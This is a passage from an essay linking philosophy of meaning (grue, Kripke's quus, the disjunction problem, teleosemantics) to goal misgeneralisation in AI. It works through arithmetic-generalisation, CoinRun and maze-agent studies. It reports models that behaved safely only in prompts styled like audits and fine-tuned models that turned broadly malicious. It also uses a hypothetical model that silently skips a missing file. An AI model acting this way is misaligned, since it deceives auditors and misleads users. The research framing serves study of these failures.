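Perhaps enough data would eventually identify the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) works through an example in which either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some critical time t. One learner conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the version of grue with that date. This learner eventually settles on whichever possibility is true. Another learner, which always expects the next emerald to be blue, never reaches the truth if all emeralds are green.

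The argument assumes nothing against grue, and it works equally well for people who speak in terms of "grue" and "bleen". But a learner that succeeds never finds out that it has, because even after a million green emeralds the critical time may still be in the future. The result also depends on which possibilities are considered. With some other sets of possibilities, the same reasoning supports predicting grue from a run of green emeralds.

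The limit argument also works only if the examples eventually include the decisive case. A developer who collects only more programming jobs is like someone who keeps examining emeralds but never reaches t. In the ten-feature example, labelling the remaining 1,000 cases would identify the property, but relabelling the same 24 cases a million times would rule out no further candidates.

### Shared practice

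Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, solves the problem without looking for a fact about the individual. On this account, we can properly say that Jones means plus if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough and any mistakes are not bizarre. A grocer who hands over five apples when asked for five passes this test. Because the community corrects people, "the right answer" has a meaning that an isolated speaker's confidence could not give it.

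Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so the whole community could be skadding without anyone noticing. Even if the solution works, it mainly concerns S, the intended extension. A community that argues about what counts as admitting failure helps settle what the specification covers, but its agreement does not show what a model has learned. A model that users continually correct is in a better position than one trained once on a fixed set of scores, but only if somebody notices the missing file and complains.

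### Sums longer than those in training

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. It argues that a model's success on test cases, even unfamiliar ones, only adds to a finite record of use and cannot by itself establish that the model has the general rule. A correct answer to 68 + 57 rules out Kripke's original quus, but it doesn't rule out any variant that departs from addition only at larger numbers.

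Addition is a convenient test because the rule is the same for longer numbers. Barman and colleagues expected a model that had learned the rule to still add correctly when the numbers were longer than those in its training, perhaps with a gradual decline in accuracy. They trained six fairly small models, typically on 50,000 sums each, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the results for three of them.

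| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Added number encoding | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
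| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Added number encoding | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The column decoder gives the model digits already sorted into columns and produces the answer from the units upwards. The added encoding supplies numerical information alongside the text, and extra training signals encourage the model to track features such as carries. The column positions mark which column each digit belongs to but don't specify how to add or carry.

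The Lucie rows illustrate the argument about preferences well. Both versions got about 99 per cent of the sums right at the trained lengths, but one was more than twice as accurate as the other when the numbers were one or two digits longer. Since the two scored almost the same at the trained lengths, the difference came from the structure that the researchers had added. The contrast is larger in the Qwen rows, but the comparison is less clean because the ordinary version had not mastered the trained lengths either.

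Barman and colleagues tested two other remedies on a different task, deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive. They first gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the procedure in its prompt: assume "true", scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small models from scratch to write out each intermediate step. These models handled longer sequences than models trained on final answers alone, but they also failed once the sequences were long enough.

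### A different rule or a limit of execution

A person who understands addition will usually get a 35-digit sum wrong without paper, so failure on long sums doesn't show that a model has learned something like quus. A quus-like rule would produce a specific answer, such as 5, but an accuracy score records only that the answer was wrong.

However, occasional slips can't explain the collapse. If Lucie-7B's 1.4 per cent error rate at trained lengths came from random slips on numbers of about 15 digits, the same rate of slips per digit would cause errors in about 3 per cent of sums with 32-digit numbers. But the model got 86 per cent wrong when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training.

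The models may instead have had trouble reading the longer numbers. The large gain from column positions fits this explanation, because the positions don't supply a method of addition. After ordinary training of one model, Llama-3.2-1B, Barman and colleagues could read the last digit of the sum from its internal activity only 12.7 per cent of the time, where chance is 10 per cent. With the added number encoding, the figure rose to 84.8 per cent, yet the model still failed on longer sums. This check used numbers below 1,000, so it is weak evidence of how the model represents long ones. The researchers accept that their tests do not fully separate reading a number from applying the rule.

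One test of abstraction separates finding a rule from carrying it out. It uses 214 pairs of school mathematics problems, and the two problems in each pair have the same structure but different stories and numbers. In one pair, the first problem says that Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula (a − b − c)d, using variables the researchers supply, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks.

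Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the new problems directly, and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 problems and applied it correctly to 181 of them. When the largest quantities had 13 digits, it again wrote 191 correct formulas but applied only 90 correctly. With these larger quantities, it solved 43.5 per cent of all problems using its formulas and 45.3 per cent when the researchers gave it the same values and asked for the answer without a formula. This evidence points to a limit of execution, because the model had the right formula and failed at the arithmetic.

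The recursion test is harder to interpret. The prompt told the model how to do column addition by applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output, and to record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on 5-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. But even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct answers had correctly recorded steps. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It evidently didn't find the sum by the procedure it wrote out. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the model followed the stated rule, and errors are also weak evidence that it learned a different one.

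These were open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and gave none of the models a calculator, so the scores do not show what the strongest current systems can do. They do show that for these models M departs from addition on long numbers, whatever the cause. The remedy depends on the cause. A calculator would help a model that has the right rule but makes arithmetic mistakes, though not one that has learned to report only crashes.

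## When the reward is right and the model learns another property

If the grader would have marked down the summary that skipped the missing sales file, the mismatch is between G, the rewarded extension, and M, the learned extension. The best-known form of this mismatch is goal misgeneralisation. Much of the evidence for it comes from agents in simple games, where researchers can write a reward that is certainly correct.

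### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, which vary a good deal, but in training the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

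"Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same points in every training level, so the reward could not separate them. The learned extension is shifted relative to the rewarded one. M contains some cases outside G, such as running past a coin to the end wall, and it leaves out some cases inside G, such as picking up a coin halfway along. (The agent was not quite blind to coins. It missed them somewhat less often than a policy that treated them as invisible would have.)

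An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would also have scored badly, but that would be a failure of capability. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare the average probability of the agent's path under agents that each pursue some reward with its average probability under policies that pursue nothing in particular. If the first probability is higher and the test reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

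Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. The share needed varies between games, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games with similar ambiguities. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the intended and wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10 per cent of the levels. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

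They also prove that a few informative levels may not help. Suppose each level gives at most 1 point, and training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.05 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 3 per cent of levels, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.03 points on average. Training can therefore stop with that agent, even though the reward was correct in every level.

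Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by training on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score, since the two goals tend to conflict on those levels. Agents trained with their strongest version avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when the goals conflicted on only one level in 100,000. But that version computed the best achievable score exactly. When the program had to estimate it from experience, one variant did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The approach also needs a way to reach the levels where the goals conflict, which the developer with only programming jobs lacks.

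These researchers built the ambiguity into their games on purpose, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where it was unintended. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start. It gained points for visiting the right next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. In a later test, a new partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties as they came in.

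The reward never depended on following anyone, but training included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner unusually easy to follow. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to go wrong, so those examples give little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

### Coloured shapes in mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a much larger and more systematic set of agents to study how to tell in advance which goal an agent will learn. Each agent moved through small, randomly generated mazes, which it saw as images, to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

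The 12 training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. The second part of the study added agents trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward, and brought the total to 298.

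After training, Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects. They added green and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 trials and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Training had rewarded no particular behaviour in most of these mazes.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, which suggests that an agent can learn a wrong goal that is still stable and measurable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent would choose A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), the formula that reward models use for human preferences. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring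 object was the one that the agent chose more often.

Shape usually outweighed colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in a different maze. Their agent, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Both teams used the same learning algorithm on images, so we can't assume that agents generally prefer shape, even in mazes.

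Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages had a strong effect in such cases, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

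### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. It does this by simulating a very small substitute for the agent going through the same training, without inspecting the agent's own network of 4.8 million parameters.

1. The substitute has ten adjustable numbers, the latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. A fixed table turns them into a value for each feature, and an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The table controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
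2. The values give choice probabilities. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. The method then simulates training. If p is the predicted probability of reaching the rewarded object, the method repeatedly adjusts the latent variables to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term is largest when the outcome is uncertain, so it stops the value from growing forever. Without a distractor, training levels off when v = 1/τ. A second stage starts from wherever the first one ended.
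4. Finally, the method compares the predicted probabilities with what the real agents did, and adjusts the table, τ and the common starting value to reduce the mismatch. These come to 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

The third step assumes the reward is correct but still produces different goals, because the table determines how credit for the reward is divided among features. Dividing credit between length and questions answered in a reward model poses the same problem, except that here the fitted table determines the division.

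### A red ring or a black cross

Suppose an agent has trained only on a red cross and now has to choose between a red ring and a black cross. Each object has one feature of the old goal. Brown and Young's fitted numbers (τ = 0.698, and a starting value of −0.372 for every latent variable) give these feature values:

| Feature | Before training | Change | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | +0.92 | −0.19 |
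| Cross | −0.27 | +1.90 | 1.63 |
| Black | −0.94 | +0.04 | −0.90 |
| Ring | −0.92 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

The red cross's value starts at −1.38, and training raises it to 1/0.698, or about 1.43. About two thirds of the increase goes to "cross" and one third to "red". "Ring" loses value although the agent has never seen a ring, because the table is set up so that raising the value of "cross" lowers the value of "ring".

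The black cross is then worth 1.63 − 0.90 = 0.73, and the red ring is worth −0.19 − 1.15 = −1.34. The cross therefore has a weight of e^0.73, or about 2.07, the ring has a weight of e^(−1.34), or about 0.26, and reaching neither has a weight of 1. The method predicts that the agent will reach the black cross first in about 62 per cent of trials, the red ring in 8 per cent, and neither in 30 per cent. What the agent has learned is much closer to "cross" than to "red", though the reward did not distinguish between them.

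Suppose the agent is first trained on a red diamond. By the end of that stage red is worth 0.67, so the red cross begins the second stage at −0.04 instead of −1.38, and its value has to rise only about half as much. Cross ends at 0.28 and red at 1.15. The predicted choices become 31.5 per cent for the black cross, 31.6 per cent for the red ring and 37 per cent for neither. This agent has no preference between the cross and the ring, while the agent without the earlier stage clearly prefers the cross, even though both finished their training on the same object with the same reward. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food when a bell rings learns little about a light that comes on with the bell.

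If the agent trains on the red cross first and the red diamond second, the prediction is 54 per cent for the black cross and 21 per cent for the red ring, so changing the order of the same two rewards changes the goal the agent learns.

These are the method's predictions, which are good but not perfect. Across all the agents, it correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, or 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young excluded trials in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.28 per cent on the first measure, so the earlier stage matters. A version given both stages without their order scored 87.10 per cent, almost as good as the full method. Order can matter a great deal for particular pairs of goals even if it accounts for little of the overall variation.

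The method also did well on kinds of training left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers only to one-stage agents, the average mismatch for two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing all three outcomes equally often. This is the study's most impressive result, since a developer would usually want to forecast the effect of a training stage before running it.

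### A narrower case: safety that depends on writing style

Language models can also learn only some of the cases that a reward covers. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 experiment in which models received harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models came to rely on the style, behaving safely in what looked like a test and unsafely in what looked like ordinary use. IBM Research gives the example of an auditor who writes formally and a user who makes typos. A model with this habit would pass the audit but fail to refuse harmful requests written in styles that the auditor didn't test.

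The researchers blame hidden correlations in the training environment, which a correct reward does not remove. But the experiment may not be purely a case of the gap between G and M. According to IBM Research, the models stumbled on the exploit, were rewarded for it and then used it more. If the grader rewarded unsafe answers to casually written prompts, the reward was also partly at fault. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can tie safety to a surface feature than that it will do so under a correct reward.

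### A wider case: emergent misalignment

In the best-known example of a model learning too much, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that had a security hole in it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen dataset. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

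*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which the effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course. Only the situation differed, so the model had learned something about giving people bad code without telling them, not simply to write insecure code.

Betley and colleagues trained on example answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect with reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance, law or health. The graders worked as intended, and most of the models learned to earn nearly full reward. As training went on, the models' answers to 44 unrelated questions also became more malicious. The researchers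 saw the same spread in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on bad advice. After training on wrong car advice, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

The models in these experiments learned a property that covers many more cases than the rewarded one. A reward carries far less information than a full example answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model already had. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for the ones that became more active after the harmful training. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the effect best. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered models suppressed them.

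*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a stronger test on a single open model. Blocking the relevant part of the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

Another explanation is that the model learns whichever rule is easiest to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work arguing that "be generally harmful" is a more stable solution than "be harmful only about code" and fits the training examples better. That would make the broad rule easier to learn, much as "go right" seems to have been easier to learn than "reach the coin".

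Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts was from its activity on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts furthest from the training data drew the least evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that internal activity before fine-tuning predicts alignment scores afterwards.

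Format mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the effect dropped by an average of 52.5 per cent across the models and datasets they compared. They also found almost no similarity between the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on medical advice and the one in a model trained on insecure code.

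This last result is a problem for any theory on which all harmful training activates the same persona. The distance result is less decisive. Li and colleagues point out that a model instructed to play an evil character shows no such pattern, so fine-tuning does not simply switch the whole model to an evil character. But a persona that some prompts activate more than others would also produce the pattern, and the blocking experiment is hard to explain without a shared feature. The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels.

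Some of the models may also merely be damaged. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) controls for this by training pairs of models that differ only in the answers they learn from. The harmful answers still produced the larger shift, so loss of ability alone can't account for it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent cure for the misalignment depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but when the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned again. This is a reason for caution about the quick cure in Wang and colleagues' study, where 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

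### How far the maze results carry over

Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and were trained only on mazes, in at most two stages. The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent. The researchers had a complete list of the objects' features because they had drawn the objects themselves. Nobody has such a list for honesty, and the value of an honest answer may not be a sum of separate parts. We therefore can't infer anything about language models from the particular findings about crosses and colours.

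Large language models can learn a different property from the intended one even when their examples are correct. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question first, which fits all ten examples.

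Showing that the reward was correct is much harder with commercial models. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But during the model's training, raters were instructed to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have rewarded the shoplifting advice. The main advantage of the game studies is that they avoid this difficulty in showing that the reward was correct.

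Early training plausibly shapes later learning in language models too, since they go through many more stages than the maze agents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines a close parallel, in which models first train on a written set of values and then earn reward for misbehaving. In one experiment, the second stage tied harmful answers to an arbitrary opening phrase. This shows how easily reinforcement learning can attach behaviour to a cue, but the reward itself depended on the phrase, so the model learned what was rewarded.

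The most useful parallel is probably the role of similarity. In the mazes, training on one object raised the value of others depending on how similarly the network treated them, and the fitted table measures that similarity. Li and colleagues found a comparable pattern in language models by measuring similarity directly, before any harmful training. A developer could likewise measure how close prompts with missing files are to the programming jobs in the training set. A large distance would be a sign that the habit of reporting failures might not extend to those prompts. However, Li and colleagues tested their measure on malicious answers, and candour about missing files may spread differently.

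## Whether a wrong response is an error or a different concept

When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin to the wall at the end of the level, it may be looking for the coin and be mistaken about where it is. Or it may be looking for the wall, which always stood next to the coin in training, and have located it correctly. The same two explanations are possible when a model skips the third sales file without comment. The model may have wrongly registered all four files as present, or it may have detected that one was missing but not counted that as failing to do the task.

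The remedy depends on whether the model made an error or has a different concept. A model that made an error needs better information, such as a list of the files it received. A model with a different concept will write the same summary even when given that list, so it needs further training.

We can't use the learned extension M to decide whether the agent has made an error or learned a different concept. M contains whatever the model treats as having the property on most runs, so running to the wall belongs to M whether or not the agent is mistaken. This definition lets us count an occasional slip as a mistake, but not something the model does every time. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to explain a brain state's content, or what the state represents.

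### The horse and the frog

On the simplest theory of content, a brain state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that this theory rules out error, because any cause that might have counted as a mistake becomes part of what the state represents. Suppose a certain state occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. On this theory the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", so the person who sees the horse has made no mistake, though we would like to say that they mistook it for a dog.

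Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content turns into a list joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives "dog-or-blow-to-the-head" as another unwanted result. Fodor's solution was that the state means "dog" if horses cause it only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if horses never did. By that test, the CoinRun agent's goal seems to be the wall, since the agent runs there when there is no coin and mostly ignores coins elsewhere.

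The standard example in this debate is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond, such things are usually flies. The state that triggers the snap could represent a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps at a moving black pellet, it has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

Correlation can't decide between these readings. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that AI models come to represent the same underlying reality as they grow. The evidence for it is that larger models increasingly agree about which inputs resemble each other. Landau and Keren object that this agreement does not establish what any internal state represents, or which of its occurrences are errors. Two CoinRun agents could agree perfectly about which levels are alike while both tracked walls.

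They also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that chance correlations between a model's internal activity and outside features multiply as models grow. Much of the reported agreement disappeared after correcting for this. The problem in the coin example is simpler because the correlation is real. In the training levels, any internal state that tracks the coin's position tracks the end wall just as well.

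### What training kept the state for

One way to distinguish an error from a different concept is to use a thing's history to identify its function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because natural selection favored hearts that pumped. So a heart is defective if it can't pump, but not if it pumps well without making a noise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske use functions of this kind to explain what mental states represent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on human feedback can give language models the kind of history that such functions require.

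For Millikan, what a state represents depends on what had to be true for its use to succeed in the past. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the small dark thing was food, so the state that triggers snapping represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Running to the end of the level earned points only because the coin was there. By the same reasoning, the state that drives the run represents the coin, and an agent that runs to a bare wall has made an error.

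Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that Millikan's theory can give odd results. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will walk up to it, so Pietroski concludes that the state represents red. The CoinRun agent seems very similar to a kimu, with the wall corresponding to red and the coin to safety.

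Millikan accepts the result about the kimu, but other historical theories conflict with hers. Karen Neander argues that evolution can select a visual system only for responses that the system can make. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so on her view the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. If the agent's network never responded to the coin as such, her theory implies that the network represents the wall.

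Dretske's version is harder to apply. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its conditions using a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. An internal state of the bird correlates with red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The state then represents red pellets. In the agent's case, an internal state correlated with both the coin and the wall, and either correlation could satisfy the third condition. Dretske saw this difficulty in bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down to oxygen-free mud. If someone lures the bacteria upwards with a bar magnet, the bacteria are mistaken about oxygen but not about magnetism, and their history fits both descriptions.

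The best-known objection to all these theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, but he has no history, so on these theories his brain states have no functions and represent nothing. Suppose an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match those of the trained CoinRun agent exactly. Both networks would run past the same coins, but on Millikan's theory only the trained one would be making a mistake.

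Defenders of the theory, such as Millikan and Neander, reply that our intuitions about Swampman can't settle what representation is, just as people's intuitions in 1700 couldn't settle what water is made of. That may be a good defence, but a developer wants to know what a model will do next, and the two networks would always do the same thing in the same level.

### What the state responds to now

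A developer could ignore the agent's training history and list the situations that make it run now. Moving the coin makes little difference and the agent keeps heading for the wall, so it is responding to the wall. On this account, the agent is responding correctly to walls rather than making an error about the coin.

The main difficulty is again the disjunction problem. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares someone with normal vision to someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches left for objects on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their internal states carry just as much information about the objects as the first person's, so an account based only on information gives no basis for saying that one of them is wrong.

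Counting only what triggers the state in good conditions would rule out a horse that looks like a dog in poor light, since it would not look like one in daylight. But this doesn't settle whether the agent's state represents the coin or the wall, because the obvious good conditions for the agent are the training levels, where the two always coincided.

### How the rest of the system uses the state

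The third account is based on what the rest of the system does with a state once it occurs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role in a computation captures its content. For example, a state might represent that two shapes are the same because of the part it plays in working out the answer.

On this account, what the agent's state represents depends on how the network's later layers use it. If they use it only to keep the agent moving right, regardless of any coin, it represents the end of the level, and does so correctly. If they check for a coin on arrival and turn the agent back when there isn't one, the state looks more like a mistaken belief about a coin. The agent's behaviour suggests the first, although coins did have some effect on it.

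How a system uses an internal state may not be enough to determine what the state represents. A frog's motor system uses a visual state to aim at frog food, but we can equally say that it aims at small dark moving things. We need a standard of success to call one of these descriptions correct.

Nicholas Shea takes the standard of success partly from learning. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and feedback stabilises the behaviour that works. Functions can therefore come from learning or design as well as evolution, provided that the states reliably guide successful behaviour. In CoinRun, the feedback came from coins. If that feedback sets the standard of success, the agent is mistaken after all, even if its later layers contain nothing about coins.

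*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) takes the standard from the people who design, deploy or use the system. The paper compares a network's parts to the minerals in Roman concrete. Those minerals formed microscopic structures that made the concrete last in seawater. The Romans knew nothing about the structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it served the builders' purpose. In the same way, part of a network can have a function that no engineer knows about. So if a developer deploys the agent to collect coins and it runs past one, the developer can say that something in the agent is malfunctioning.

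That is a reasonable way to talk about a fault, but it makes the agent's failure an error no matter what the agent has learned, because the standard is S, the intended extension. We already knew that the agent's behaviour departs from S. To choose a remedy, the developer needs to know what would make the agent behave differently.

### Selection of and selection for

The historical theories depend on what training favoured a state for, which the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates with a toy that sorts marbles by passing them through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and the square ones are other colours. Only red marbles get through, but they get through because they are round, so there is selection of red marbles but selection for roundness.

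*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it in evolution. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait are fitter on average, while selection for a trait means that having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Fodor had argued that only a conscious chooser or a law of nature could make claims about selection for a trait true. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms, as the toy does, and that Fodor accepted that the toy's mechanism determines what it sorts for.

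Suppose a program rewards the closing report on a failed job whenever the report contains the words "test failed", and every report rewarded in training is candid. Training then selects candid reports, but it selects them for the phrase. The developer can find this out by grading two more reports, a candid one that says "two checks still don't pass" and an evasive one that includes "test failed". The program will reward only the evasive one. Researchers used the same idea when they added invented details or extra spaces to responses to find out what reward models were rewarding.

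In CoinRun, the reward was for touching the coin, because the points moved whenever the coin did. But the agent touched the coin by running right, so running right also helped earn the points, unlike the marbles' colour, which played no causal part. Similarly, the frog got fed by detecting small dark moving things. Sober's distinction rules out features that played no causal part, such as the colour of the background, but it leaves both the coin and the rightward run as candidates. The reward therefore doesn't establish that the agent learned about coins and is mistaken when it runs past one.

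### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Another possibility is that the agent pursues the reward itself. Alex Turner argued against expecting this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. When someone bites into a pizza, the taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Most of those thoughts are about things like the nearby pizza shop, not about reward. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and pick it up. A robot that later discovers what the button does has no obvious motive to press it. Pressing it would also tend to turn the robot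 into one that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish. This is consistent with the simple training formula given earlier, in which the score r sets the size and direction of the update but need not be part of what the model sees.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects agents for getting high reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, Turner argues that selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects. Sober would call this selection *of* agents that reach red objects, not selection *for* reaching them, since redness did nothing to earn the reward. Turner's main point still holds, because an agent that pursues red objects and one that pursues reward get the same training score, so selecting on that score doesn't favour the one that pursues reward.

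However, a training method that merely strengthens behaviour can still produce a system that follows reward. Suppose a simple network chooses between two levers, and only the left one pays. It learns to choose left, and goes on doing so after the right lever starts paying instead. Now suppose a second network can take in its past rewards, and the paying lever changes often during training. It can learn to switch after a few failures, even once its weights are fixed. The same training method can build both networks, so we can't infer from the method that no trained system will pursue reward. (The second network may still be using reward only as a clue to the right lever, so it isn't necessarily a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.)

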